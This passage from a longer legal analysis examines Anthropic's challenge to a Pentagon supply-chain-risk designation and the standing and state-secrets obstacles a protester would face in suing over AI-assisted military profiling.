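Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had said, "For the life of me, I don’t see any evidence of maliciousness", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. She argued in her dissent that the other items in the statute's list, sabotage, malicious functions and stolen data, are the work of "nefarious actors" who rely on deception, and that "manipulate" should carry the same sense. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority turned to a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different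 threats. Henderson's reading seems better, because "manipulation" in a list that begins with sabotage does not usually suggest a published licence term. But the statute does not include the word "adversary", so the question remains open.

Henderson also warned that, under the majority's definition, any contractor "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable would present "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

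Suppose a mapping company sells the Army software for training exercises only, and the software locks when someone opens it during a real operation. The company disclosed the limit and the Army signed the contract. Under the majority's definitions, the company still controls how the product operates and declines to allow a use. To blacklist the company, the Pentagon would also have to find that exclusion was necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. But judges tend to defer to the Pentagon on both points, and the majority said that national security assessments called for "more deference".

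### Can a commander depend on a supplier that may refuse?

The Pentagon's argument about wartime supply also applies to a developer acting in good conscience. If a mission fails because a model refused to help, the consequences for the soldiers involved are the same whatever the developer's motives. A rifle fires regardless of what its manufacturer thinks of the target, but a language model may refuse a task because of how its developer trained it, even when nobody has time to argue or switch to another product. Testing helps, but only with the situations that testers think of. A developer that reserves the right to judge military uses might also train its next model to be stricter.

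Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, and that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security". But he thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful uses of a tool that missions depend on. The D.C. Circuit took a similar view in April, when it refused to suspend the designation. It weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict".

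Claude also reached the military through other companies' products, so ending Anthropic's contract alone would not have solved the Pentagon's problem. This is the best reason for using a statute that covers subcontractors.

Nearly everyone involved, including Amodei, accepts that the Pentagon may buy its AI elsewhere, but they dispute whether it needed to label Anthropic a security risk to do so. The Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but chose a rarely used statute instead. The Justice Department also conceded to Judge Lin that, without relying on the section 3252 designation, the Pentagon could direct contractors not to use Claude to write military software. This suggests that a milder option was available for subcontractors too. The wartime argument therefore strongly supports replacing a vendor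 but gives much less reason to blacklist it.

Trade associations stressed the effects on other companies. In a brief that Judge Lin quoted, they described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and contractors unsure what to do about products already containing work done with Claude. TechNet (2026), an association of technology companies, joined CCIA and two other groups in supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit. CCIA later wrote that the ruling had turned a defence against foreign espionage into a potentially coercive procurement tool. These groups represent vendors, which want to set their own terms, but their members include firms that compete with Anthropic or had no part in its dispute.

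Civil liberties groups focused on free speech. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026) filed a brief before Judge Lin with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute and others. The ACLU (2026) and the Center for Democracy & Technology supported Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit, stressing the importance of its public advocacy for limits on AI. The government had told Judge Lin that a contract negotiation involved no protected speech. She rejected that position, and the D.C. Circuit also treated Anthropic's advocacy as protected. The courts now disagree mainly about the Pentagon's motive.

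### Where the cases stand

In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the majority gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Judge Lin's, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it probably would. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed earlier rulings favouring the executive branch.

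The government had separately appealed Judge Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Washington case had not been settled by mid-November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing. Unless a higher court intervenes, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems, but Judge Lin's ruling removes the wider bans on Anthropic's business.

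### What a vendor that alleges a breach might expect

No court has decided a case in which a vendor accused the Pentagon of breaking a compliance-based clause, so any claim about how these rulings would affect such a vendor is an inference.

Suppose OpenAI publicly accuses the Pentagon of breaching the March ban by profiling the protesters. OpenAI would be in a better position than Anthropic because it has already agreed to "all lawful purposes", so the Pentagon could not say that it had refused an essential term. The accusation also would not change how the model works, so it would be hard to describe the accusation as manipulating or denying anything. If the Pentagon blacklisted OpenAI a few days later, the D.C. Circuit's reasoning about the order of events would help the company, because the accusation would look like the cause when there was no failed negotiation to explain the decision.

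Pentagon officials, however, could answer that they no longer knew whether OpenAI would support lawful work at a critical moment. The D.C. Circuit counted a disagreement about whether the contract allowed a particular operation as evidence of risk, and any allegation of breach involves a similar disagreement.

OpenAI would be in more danger if it acted on its accusation. Suspending the service, or adjusting a classifier to block the analyst's requests, would "deny" a use in the sense the majority adopted. OpenAI's control of its own safety systems, which it presents as better protection, could therefore make the company easier to designate as a risk. OpenAI would reply that it had blocked only illegal surveillance, and a court might well hesitate to hold that national security requires a supplier to help break the law. But the company's reasons don't count under the test, so OpenAI could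 still lose.

The procedure would also favour the Pentagon, which could claim urgency, exclude OpenAI at once and hear OpenAI's objections later. OpenAI would then have 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, and it would have to defend its conduct without publicly describing the classified profiles that had prompted that conduct.

A breach claim would probably win OpenAI a token sum, while a blacklisting could cost it billions. Even if OpenAI completely defeated a blacklisting, the Pentagon would not have to keep buying its models. Other customers might leave too. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reported that contractors might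 become more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. This could happen without any threat from the Pentagon, because companies have already seen what it did to Anthropic.

OpenAI might prefer to raise the profiles privately with the contracting officer. That would carry less risk and might persuade the command to stop, but the protesters would still not know the profiles existed.

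## Can people who fear they were watched sue?

The protesters can sue over their own Fourth Amendment rights without OpenAI's help. But a protester would have to establish standing, starting with proof of an injury, before a judge would consider whether the profiles were lawful. Here the injury would be the profile itself, and federal courts usually dismiss lawsuits from people who only suspect that the government has watched them.

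### The Army's files on protesters

In the summer of 1967, President Lyndon Johnson sent troops to Detroit to help local authorities control riots. Afterwards, the Army decided it needed better information about such disturbances and began collecting reports on public events that might lead to disorder. Most of the material came from newspapers and other publications. The police supplied some, and Army agents attended open meetings and noted who spoke and roughly how many people came. The Army sent the reports to its posts around the country and stored them in a computer data bank at Fort Holabird, Maryland.

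A group of activists sued, basing their account of the system on a magazine article from January 1970. They argued that the system's existence discouraged people from speaking and protesting, which lawyers call a chilling effect, but they did not complain of anything the Army had done to them in particular. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that this was not enough. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a plaintiff must claim "specific present objective harm or a threat of specific future harm".

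The activists' lawyer had weakened their case by admitting that these clients were "not people, obviously, who are cowed and chilled" and were speaking for more timid Americans. When the trial judge asked what threat they faced, the lawyer suggested that the Army might one day put the people on its list in military prisons. The judge replied that a court could still order their release.

Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, called the objection to standing "too transparent for serious argument". The activists alleged that the Army kept files on virtually every activist group in the country, including the NAACP and the ACLU, and sent undercover agents into some of them. Justice William Rehnquist, who cast the deciding vote, refused to step aside even though he had argued the government's side of the dispute before Congress as a Justice Department official. If he had stepped aside, a tie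 would have left the activists' appeals court victory in place.

Burger described the ruling as narrow and said that courts could still hear people whom the military had actually injured or threatened. The invented protesters fit that description better than the activists did. The appeals court had found that nobody had shown the Army gathering more than a good newspaper reporter could, but the analyst traced thousands of phones to the places where their owners slept and wrote a page on each American. A protester who had a copy of their own page would have a much better case than the activists had. Without it, they would know only that the military has the data and the tools.

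### The lawyers who expected to be overheard

Congress added Section 702 to FISA in July 2008. On the day it became law, a group of American lawyers, journalists, researchers and organisations asked a court to declare it unconstitutional. Their work required them to call and email people abroad who were likely to interest US intelligence agencies. Scott McKay, for example, represented Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, whom the government accused of planning the September 2001 attacks. Joanne Mariner, a human rights researcher, tracked down people whom the CIA had sent to countries that tortured them, and spoke to former detainees and their relatives in Jordan, Pakistan and elsewhere.

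An appeals court let them sue because there was an "objectively reasonable likelihood" that the government would intercept their messages. The Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) reversed that decision by five votes to four. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that the plaintiffs' fear depended on five guesses:

1. The government would target the foreigners they talked to. Section 702 did not allow it to target the plaintiffs, who were Americans.
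2. It would use Section 702 and not some other method, such as an individual FISA order, Executive Order 12333 or help from a foreign intelligence service.
3. The FISC would approve the government's procedures.
4. The government would succeed in intercepting the foreigners' messages.
5. The plaintiffs' own messages would be among them.

The legal authority for an interception mattered even if the interception was certain, because the plaintiffs challenged only Section 702. If the government intercepted a call under Executive Order 12333, Section 702 would not have caused the injury.

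Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought common sense was enough to conclude that the government would probably intercept the plaintiffs' communications. The government had a strong motive to listen to people connected with terrorism suspects, and the equipment to do it. It had already intercepted about 10,000 calls and 20,000 emails involving another of McKay's clients. The FISC was unlikely to block the surveillance, since in 2011 it approved 1,674 of the government's 1,676 applications and the government withdrew the other two. Breyer compared doubting the interception to claiming that streets will stay dry in pouring rain, and wrote that whoever makes such a claim should have to explain why.

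Breyer's factual argument is stronger than Alito's. The plaintiffs had many contacts, and only one plaintiff needed standing for the case to proceed, so at least one interception could be likely even if the five uncertain steps make any single one look unlikely. Suppose, with invented figures, that they had 50 contacts, each with an independent 5% chance of being a target. The chance that the government was targeting at least one would be about 92%. Alito's best point was that nobody outside the government could tell which authority it would use. Breyer answered that many of the contacts were not agents of a foreign power, so the older parts of FISA did not cover them and Section 702 did.

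The plaintiffs also said they had already been harmed, because they avoided some calls, spoke in generalities and had to travel to meet people in person. Alito replied that they could not "manufacture standing" by spending money to avoid something that might never happen. Otherwise, anyone could get an easier test for standing "for the price of a plane ticket", as a lower-court judge had put it. He also noted that the government had been intercepting McKay's client under an older law, so McKay had reason to be careful before Section 702 existed.

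Breyer thought this conflicted with a 2010 case in which the court let alfalfa farmers sue over genetically modified seed, partly because they would have to pay to test their crops for contamination. Alito answered that the farmers had evidence that modified alfalfa was growing within range of the bees that pollinated theirs. That difference is real, but it comes from the subject matter, since a farmer can find out what the neighbours are planting and McKay could not look at the NSA's list of targets.

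In a footnote, Alito acknowledged that the court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm in place of near certainty, but he said these plaintiffs would have failed that test too. In 2014 the court stated the two tests as alternatives, so a protester worried about future profiling could try to show a substantial risk of it. The protester would still need facts about what the command was doing.

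### The case for a strict rule

The majorities in both cases relied on the separation of powers. The Constitution lets federal courts decide "cases" and "controversies" but gives them no general power to supervise the president or Congress. In the Army case, Burger said the activists really wanted to use a court's subpoena power to investigate military intelligence themselves. He thought Congress was better suited to that work because it has committees and controls government spending.

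The history of the Army's program supports him. Congress had become concerned by early 1970, and a Senate subcommittee held hearings. The Army reviewed its own system and destroyed the data bank's records, except for one copy it kept for the lawsuit. No court had ordered any of this. But the senators could act because they knew about the program. His argument is weaker when Congress knows no more about a program than the people who want to sue.

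The other defence is that a lawsuit could reveal who is under surveillance. During the argument in *Clapper*, someone suggested that the government could tell a judge privately whether it was intercepting the plaintiffs' communications. In a footnote, Alito called this "puzzling". He wrote that the plaintiffs had to prove their injury, and that a terrorist could use the same procedure to learn whether the government was watching. Even if the terrorist's lawyer kept the secret, the judge's decision on whether to dismiss the case would reveal it, since a dismissal would mean that the government was not listening.

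That is a strong objection to checking plaintiffs one at a time, but it does not rebut Breyer's approach, which relied on public facts and would not have required the government to confirm anything about anyone. A court could accept that the government had probably overheard at least one of a group of lawyers without knowing which one. The objection is also weaker for the protesters. Someone who learns that they are one of several thousand people in a file learns little about whom the government particularly suspects, but does learn that the command monitors protests near its bases. The command might reasonably want to hide that from someone planning an attack.

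### The defendants who were supposed to be told

The plaintiffs in *Clapper* argued that if they could not sue, nobody could. Alito answered that this claim would not give them standing even if true, and that it was false. If the government planned to use information "obtained or derived from" Section 702 surveillance in court, it had to notify the person affected, who could then challenge the surveillance.

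Donald Verrilli, then solicitor general, had assured the Supreme Court in a July 2012 brief that the government "must provide advance notice", and he said at the hearing that a person who received it would have standing, according to Reason's *DOJ Stops Hiding Its Use of Warrantless Wiretaps, Making Constitutional Challenges Possible*. The law did require notice, but prosecutors were not giving it. The Justice Department had followed a policy of withholding it for five years, according to *In Reversal, DOJ Poised to Give Notice of Warrantless Wiretapping*, by ACLU lawyer Patrick Toomey (2013).

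Verrilli does not seem to have known. *Charlie Savage Has Inside Baseball of how Solicitor General Nudged DOJ* (Blackman, 2013) quotes a New York Times account of what happened next. In June 2013, four months after the ruling, the newspaper reported that prosecutors in Fort Lauderdale and Chicago had said they did not have to disclose whether evidence came from warrantless wiretapping. Verrilli then asked the department's National Security Division, whose lawyers had checked his briefs, to explain. He argued within the department that it had no justification for withholding this information, and prosecutors began giving notice late that year. The Intercept (2014) reported that they had notified three defendants by February 2014.

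One of the three was Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident whom the FBI arrested in 2011. He had already pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorists when he received the late notice. Prosecutors had told him about some surveillance, but not that it grew out of earlier Section 702 collection. A judge let him withdraw his plea, then refused to exclude the evidence. He pleaded guilty again on condition that he could appeal, according to *U.S. v. Hasbajrami* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York.

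On appeal in 2019, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, largely rejected Hasbajrami's complaints about how the government had collected his messages but was more receptive to those about how the FBI had later searched them, as Lawfare explains. It sent the question of the searches back to the trial court. In January 2025 the trial judge held that the FBI should have obtained a warrant before searching the Section 702 database for his messages. No court had reached that conclusion before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*.

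The judge still allowed the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith. The Intercept (2025) noted that Hasbajrami remained in prison. The Second Circuit heard another appeal on 28 April 2026, according to the ACLU (2026), which filed a brief supporting him. Alito was right that a criminal case can test this kind of surveillance, but this test came more than thirteen years after the arrest and might never have happened if a newspaper had not caught the government contradicting itself.

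Few people can use this route. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, estimated that Section 702 surveillance had 349,823 foreign targets in 2025. In the year to November 2025, the FBI searched its share of the data using 7,413 terms linked to Americans, though one person can account for several terms. In each of the last three years, the bureau opened no ordinary criminal investigation of an American on the basis of Section 702 data. An American whose messages the FBI reads is therefore unlikely to learn of it unless prosecutors bring a national security case.

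The protesters could not rely on this notice rule, because the analyst used purchased location records and FISA does not cover those. If prosecutors charged a protester with trespassing on the base, they could prove the case with security video and never mention the profile.

Alito also pointed out that communications companies could challenge Section 702 orders before the FISC. They still can while existing orders last, even though Section 702 has lapsed, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the data broker had no order to challenge, because it sold the protesters' records willingly. OpenAI wouldn't have one either, because it supplies its model under a contract.

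### What has satisfied courts since

A few months after *Clapper*, the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden gave journalists a secret FISC order that required a business division of Verizon to give the government records of all its customers' calls every day. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the Second Circuit found that the ACLU, a customer, had standing. Its case required no guessing because the order named the phone company and the government had admitted that the program existed.

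The government argued that it had not injured the ACLU unless an analyst looked at the organisation's records. The court disagreed because the ACLU was objecting to the collection of its records, which had already happened. The court then ruled that the program went beyond what Congress had authorised.

Larry Klayman, a conservative lawyer, challenged the same program with slightly weaker evidence, because he subscribed to Verizon Wireless and the leaked order covered a different Verizon division. In *Obama v. Klayman* (2015), the D.C. Circuit set aside an injunction he had won. Two of the three judges thought he had not shown that the government was likely to have his records, and the third thought he had shown just enough for the case to continue. Klayman then added a plaintiff who was a customer of the division the order covered and won a new injunction, which the appeals court suspended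 within days. The program ended later that month under a law Congress had passed in June.

Without a document like the Verizon order, plaintiffs have done best at the start of a case, when judges assume that plausible allegations are true. In its lawsuit against the NSA, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that it and its readers exchanged more than a trillion communications a year, so some must cross every major internet link. It also alleged that the NSA had to copy everything on a link to find what it wanted. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, found these allegations plausible in 2017. Eight other plaintiffs in the same case lost because they could not point to such volume. Wikimedia's case later ended on secrecy grounds.

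Plausible allegations can be enough to begin a lawsuit, but the plaintiff eventually needs evidence. Elliott Schuchardt, a Pennsylvania lawyer, alleged from leaked NSA slides and news reports that the agency was collecting practically all American email, including his. An appeals court let his lawsuit proceed in 2016. The government then disputed his factual claims, and he lost in 2019 and again on appeal in 2020 because he could not prove them with evidence a court would accept.

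Carolyn Jewel, an AT&T customer, sued in 2008 after a technician described a secret room in San Francisco where the company copied internet traffic for the NSA. The Ninth Circuit found in 2011 that her allegations were enough to give her standing to sue. A decade later, it held that she had not produced enough evidence that the government had collected her own communications.

The protesters' best substitute for the Verizon order would be a leaked copy of the profiles. A contract showing that the Pentagon had bought data from an app on a protester's phone would also help, but less, because it would support a claim over the purchase without showing that anyone at the command had looked at the data.

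### Is a secret file a concrete harm?

In 2021 the Supreme Court made standing harder to establish when it ruled in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* that a violation of a person's legal rights is not enough without a "concrete" harm. TransUnion, a credit agency, had wrongly noted in 8,185 people's files that their names might match those of terrorists or drug traffickers on a government list. The court ruled that the 1,853 people whose files had been sent to businesses could sue over the false alerts, but that the other 6,332 could not, because nobody outside the company had seen their files.

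A government lawyer could compare the protesters to the 6,332, since the supervisor marked the profiles Secret and filed them. The court compared a false credit alert to defamation, which requires that someone else receive the statement. The protesters could reasonably reply that the court also recognised other kinds of harm, including "intrusion upon seclusion" (prying into someone's private affairs), which does not require publication.

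Courts have been working out how this applies to government databases since early 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, gained access to records at several agencies. Two unions and an association of retirees sued to keep the team out of Social Security data. In April 2026 the full Fourth Circuit held that unauthorised access to sensitive records was enough like intrusion upon seclusion to count as an injury, even if nobody misused the records. The court wrote that "the unjustified intrusion upon the plaintiff's privacy is the harm" (quoted in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

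The plaintiffs still lost the order they had won against DOGE because the court said they had not shown that they were likely to suffer irreparable harm without it. The government had conceded in January that DOGE associates may have accessed data improperly, according to Government Executive's *Appeals court clears the way for DOGE to access Social Security data* (2026). In 2025, the Fourth Circuit also set aside an injunction in a related lawsuit over records at three other agencies, and it declined to reconsider, as *Mandate Issued In Unions’ DOGE Data Access Case After Rehearing Denied* (Mealey's, 2026) reported. But the ruling on standing has helped another suit over the disclosure of personal data, which a federal judge in Virginia allowed to proceed in July 2026 after the government conceded that the Fourth Circuit had rejected its argument about standing.

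Judge Julius Richardson disagreed about standing. He wrote that intrusion upon seclusion involves knowing that someone is snooping on you in particular, while DOGE had only "generalized access to a vast database", according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal*. The protesters would have a stronger case than the unions that they were individually targeted, because the analyst looked up each American and wrote about where they worshipped. But the requirement that they know about the snooping could hurt them. If the harm comes from that knowledge, the government does no harm as long as it keeps the snooping secret. That would be a strange rule, and the majority's view that the intrusion is itself the harm makes more sense.

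Unlike the protesters, the unions also did not have to guess whether the access was happening, because the government had openly sent DOGE into the agencies.

### One protester's case

Suppose a schoolteacher who attended the protest suspects that the command has a file on her. She sues the Pentagon and asks a court to order it to delete the file and stop running AI models on purchased location data. She would have to establish the following facts.

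| What the teacher must show | What evidence she might have | Her prospects |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon bought records that include her phone | News reports about purchases, a broker's public statements, the apps on her phone | Fair, if a document names the right broker |
| Someone at the command examined this protest | Probably nothing | Poor without a leak |
| The analyst linked her phone to her name | Her phone spends every night at her home address | Good, if she can prove the analyst examined her records |
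| The analyst used an AI model | Announcements that the military has such models on classified networks | Poor, because they do not mention this command or this task |
| The model processed her records | Logs that only the government and its contractors hold | Very poor |
| Using the model caused her injury | An argument about how much work the profiles would take by hand | Arguable |
| A court could remedy it | An order to delete the file | Good |

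She would need the three facts about AI only if she asked the court to stop the Pentagon from using models on purchased data, because she would then have to show that this practice injured her. McKay had the same problem with Section 702. An analyst could have made the list with ordinary mapping software, in which case her injury would have nothing to do with AI. If she asked only for the deletion of her file, the file would be her injury, and it would not matter whether a person or a model had written it.

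She could argue that nobody would have profiled her without a model. If a careful analyst needs two hours for each profile, 4,000 of them would take about four years of full-time work, and no command would spend that long profiling schoolteachers. Amodei made the same point about AI and mass surveillance, and it seems right for most of the crowd. It would work less well for the protest's organisers, whom an analyst might have looked up by hand anyway. The Pentagon could also say that software has matched phones to addresses for years, so the model only saved some clerical work. To settle this, the court would need to know how the command works, and the command would say that this is classified.

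A past injury does not prove that another is coming, so to get an order against future profiling, the teacher would have to show a substantial risk that she would attend another protest and that the command would profile her again. She could argue that the existing file continues to injure her as long as the Pentagon keeps it.

### Why the contract does not help

OpenAI's contract does not supply any of the missing facts. Alito observed that Section 702 "at most *authorizes*" the surveillance the plaintiffs feared and did not require it, so the statute's existence did not show that anyone was listening to them. Similarly, the teacher can learn from a contract for "all lawful purposes" what the Pentagon may do with a model, but not what the analyst did.

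Showing that the Pentagon had broken its promise to OpenAI would not be enough either. Under *TransUnion*, even a person whose own legal rights have been violated must show a concrete harm. A court is unlikely to let her enforce the contract as someone it was meant to benefit, and even if it did, she would still have to prove that the analyst had profiled her.

The March ban on domestic surveillance might even make the teacher's case harder. In *Clapper*, Alito counted Section 702's prohibition on targeting Americans against the plaintiffs. A Pentagon lawyer could similarly argue that the department has promised in writing not to track Americans with OpenAI's model, and that the teacher is only speculating that it broke that promise.

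## What happens to surveillance lawsuits that get past standing?

If a newspaper obtained and printed the teacher's page, she could describe a specific injury, and a judge would probably let her lawsuit begin. The Pentagon could still end it by claiming the state secrets privilege. Surveillance lawsuits with plausible plaintiffs have repeatedly ended this way, or on other grounds that let the courts avoid deciding whether the surveillance was lawful.

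### Losing a document or losing the case

When a court upholds the privilege, it normally removes the secret evidence and lets the case continue, as happened in *Reynolds*, the case about the B-29 crash. Dismissing the whole case is a much harsher step, and judges created it themselves. No statute or court rule provides for it, as Judge Marsha Berzon (2024), in *Fazaga v. FBI*, pointed out for the Ninth Circuit. (The Supreme Court has since set her ruling aside because of new facts.) Berzon described three situations in which courts may dismiss:

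1. The plaintiff cannot prove the basic claim without the secret. The teacher would lose on this ground if a court excluded her page and she had no other evidence that anyone had profiled her.
2. The secret would give the defendant a valid defence. The command might have received a specific warning that someone in the crowd planned to attack the base.
3. The secret and the usable evidence are so entangled that any trial would create an unacceptable risk of exposing the secret.

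Courts disagree about how strong a secret defence must be to end a lawsuit. In a 1984 case before the D.C. Circuit, a man said the FBI had refused to hire him because of his father's political activities. The judges read the bureau's secret explanation and saw that his father's activities were not the reason. They ended the claim because a jury might have reached a conclusion they knew to be false, which they said would be "a mockery of justice".

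The Sixth Circuit required less in 2004, when it dismissed a claim by David Tenenbaum, an engineer for the Army, that the government had investigated him for espionage only because he was Jewish. The court found it enough that the defendants needed secrets to defend themselves, whether or not the defence would have succeeded. In 2008, the Pentagon's inspector general found that Tenenbaum had faced unwelcome scrutiny because of his faith, and that this would fit a definition of discrimination.

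### The charity that had seen the evidence

In 2004 the Treasury Department accidentally gave a Top Secret document to lawyers for the Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, an Oregon charity it was investigating for links to terrorism. The FBI later took the copies back. In December 2005 The New York Times revealed that the NSA had been wiretapping some Americans' international calls without warrants. The charity and two of its lawyers then sued, saying the document showed that the NSA had listened to their calls.

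The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2007 that the program as a whole was no longer a secret, because President George W. Bush's administration had described it publicly. But the judges read the document and held that it was privileged. They also barred the plaintiffs from describing it from memory, and without that evidence the plaintiffs could not establish standing.

The plaintiffs tried again using only public evidence, including a speech in which a senior FBI official said that investigators had used surveillance in the Al-Haramain case. Judge Vaughn Walker decided that FISA overrode the state secrets privilege. When the government would not show that it had a warrant, he ruled in 2010 that the wiretapping was unlawful. He awarded the two lawyers $20,400 each, plus about $2.5 million in legal fees.

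In August 2012 the Ninth Circuit threw out the award because of sovereign immunity. FISA lets people sue for money over illegal wiretaps, but the court held that Congress had not clearly allowed such suits against the United States itself. Congress had, however, allowed suits against the United States for illegally using what a wiretap collected. The court did not decide whether the wiretapping was lawful.

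### When the public evidence runs out

After the Fourth Circuit let its lawsuit against the NSA proceed, Wikimedia supported its allegations without any secret documents, using official reports, declassified court opinions and expert testimony. The main dispute was whether the NSA had to copy everything on an internet link. A government expert said the agency could, in theory, filter out Wikimedia's traffic first.

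In 2021 the Fourth Circuit found that Wikimedia had enough evidence to take the question of standing to trial, but dismissed the case by two votes to one. A trial would have had to establish how the NSA's equipment works, and the government could not rebut Wikimedia's expert without revealing that. Judge Diana Gribbon Motz dissented, objecting that the government's only defences were far-fetched hypotheticals. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

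Motz had a point, because the government's expert described what the NSA could do, not what it does. But if the agency does skip some traffic, knowing which traffic would be useful to a foreign spy. The decisive fact can remain secret even when public evidence shows that surveillance is likely.

### Facts that everyone already knows

Wide publicity does not necessarily end the privilege. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted testimony from two contractors who had helped design the CIA's interrogation program. He hoped to give it to prosecutors in Poland, where he said the CIA had held and tortured him. Journalists had reported on the Polish prison for years, and the European Court of Human Rights had found that it existed. The US government had acknowledged his treatment but had never confirmed which country it happened in.

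The Supreme Court voted 6–3 to order his request dismissed. Justice Breyer reasoned that official confirmation adds information to even a very well-founded report, and that foreign intelligence services would trust the CIA less if it confirmed their help. Although the contractors were private citizens by then, he wrote that their confirmation would be "tantamount to a disclosure from the CIA itself". Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in dissent that the ruling protected the government from embarrassment and safeguarded no secret.

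The part about contractors may matter most to someone suing over military AI. An engineer from OpenAI or an administrator at the prime contractor might be the best witness to what the analyst did, but the government could argue that their testimony would confirm those actions on the Pentagon's behalf.

### May a judge read the secrets in private?

A judge could in principle examine secret evidence in private and rule on whether the surveillance was legal. The longest court dispute over this idea concerns Craig Monteilh, a fitness instructor and paid FBI informant. In 2006 and 2007 he pretended to convert to Islam, joined a mosque in Irvine, California, and recorded nearly all his conversations. Three Muslim men sued in 2011, alleging that the FBI had targeted them because of their religion. The FBI said that its investigation, Operation Flex, had focused on fewer than 25 people, and that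 it could not reveal who they were or why it had chosen them. A trial judge dismissed almost the entire case in 2012.

The plaintiffs turned to section 1806(f) of FISA. Under this section, when the attorney general swears that an open hearing would harm national security, a judge reviews the surveillance records privately, without the other side present, and decides whether the surveillance was lawful. The procedure usually comes up when prosecutors want to use the results of a wiretap. The Ninth Circuit held that Congress meant it to replace the state secrets privilege for electronic surveillance, even in a lawsuit against the government.

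The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in March 2022. The official summary in Justia's *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fazaga* (2022) gives two main reasons. FISA never mentions the privilege, and the two procedures serve different purposes. A judge using section 1806(f) decides whether surveillance was lawful, while a judge considering the privilege decides whether disclosure would cause harm, which is possible even if the surveillance was illegal.

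The court did not decide whether people suing the government can use section 1806(f), or whether the trial judge was right to dismiss the case. But the government can now claim the privilege even if Congress has provided for a judge to read the evidence.

When the case returned to the Ninth Circuit, Berzon found another basis for private review. She held that a defence based on secret evidence could end the religious discrimination claims only if a judge read the evidence and found that the defence would succeed. The plaintiffs could present their own evidence first. Berzon admitted that the procedure was "unorthodox" but preferred it to dismissing claims that might be sound. She suggested having an expert with security clearance sort through the files, or giving the court summaries and redacted copies. Over more than a decade, courts at three levels had already seen classified material in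 the case, and none of it had become public.

In October 2025, the Department of Justice asked the Supreme Court to step in again. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* argued that privileged evidence should be removed from the case entirely, not used to decide who wins. It quoted the Court's warning against examining such evidence "even by the judge alone, in chambers". The department also feared that the government would have to settle worthless claims to protect its secrets.

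The plaintiffs answered that they neither relied on privileged material nor wanted any. They argued in the ACLU Foundation of Southern California's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) that the government was asking for dismissal because the government itself needed secret evidence.

The A-12 case showed that the government's fear of leaks is reasonable. But the warning the government quoted comes from *Reynolds*, where it wanted only to withhold a report. Someone whose whole case is dismissed loses much more, and Tenenbaum's experience suggests that a judge should check whether the secret defence is valid.

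### The informant changes his story

The Supreme Court did not settle this argument, because the plaintiffs' main witness, Monteilh, had changed his story. In emails to both sides in 2025, he wrote that his earlier declarations were "50-60% lies" or half-truths, that the operation had lawfully followed specific evidence, and that he had organised the lawsuit as revenge on the FBI. The plaintiffs called the recantation unsworn and irrelevant to the legal question. The Justice Department said he had confirmed three of the statements under oath.

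In a brief order on 6 April in *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fazaga* (2026), the Supreme Court vacated Berzon's ruling and sent the case back to the trial court to reconsider in light of the new facts. The Court did not say whether her procedure was right.

Fifteen years after the plaintiffs sued, no court has decided whether Operation Flex was lawful. "This has been dragging on two decades. This is ridiculous," Judge David Carter said at a hearing in August (Raw Story, *'This is ridiculous'*, 2026, drawing on Politico's reporting). Monteilh then declined to confirm under oath that he had written the emails, citing a non-disclosure agreement with the FBI. In late September, Carter met him privately to deal with any state secrets before he testified (MyNewsLA, *Former FBI Informant to Testify in Mosque Surveillance Suit*, 2026). The next day, Carter asked for all of Monteilh's notes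 and scheduled another hearing for the following week (*Fed Judge Seeks More Info on Mosque Surveillance Suit*, 2026).

The government asked the court to dismiss the religious discrimination claims on secrecy grounds, but not the illegal search claims. The discrimination claims depended on the government's reasons for investigating people. A plaintiff may therefore do better by challenging how the government gathered information than by challenging why it did so.

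### Is the rule circular?

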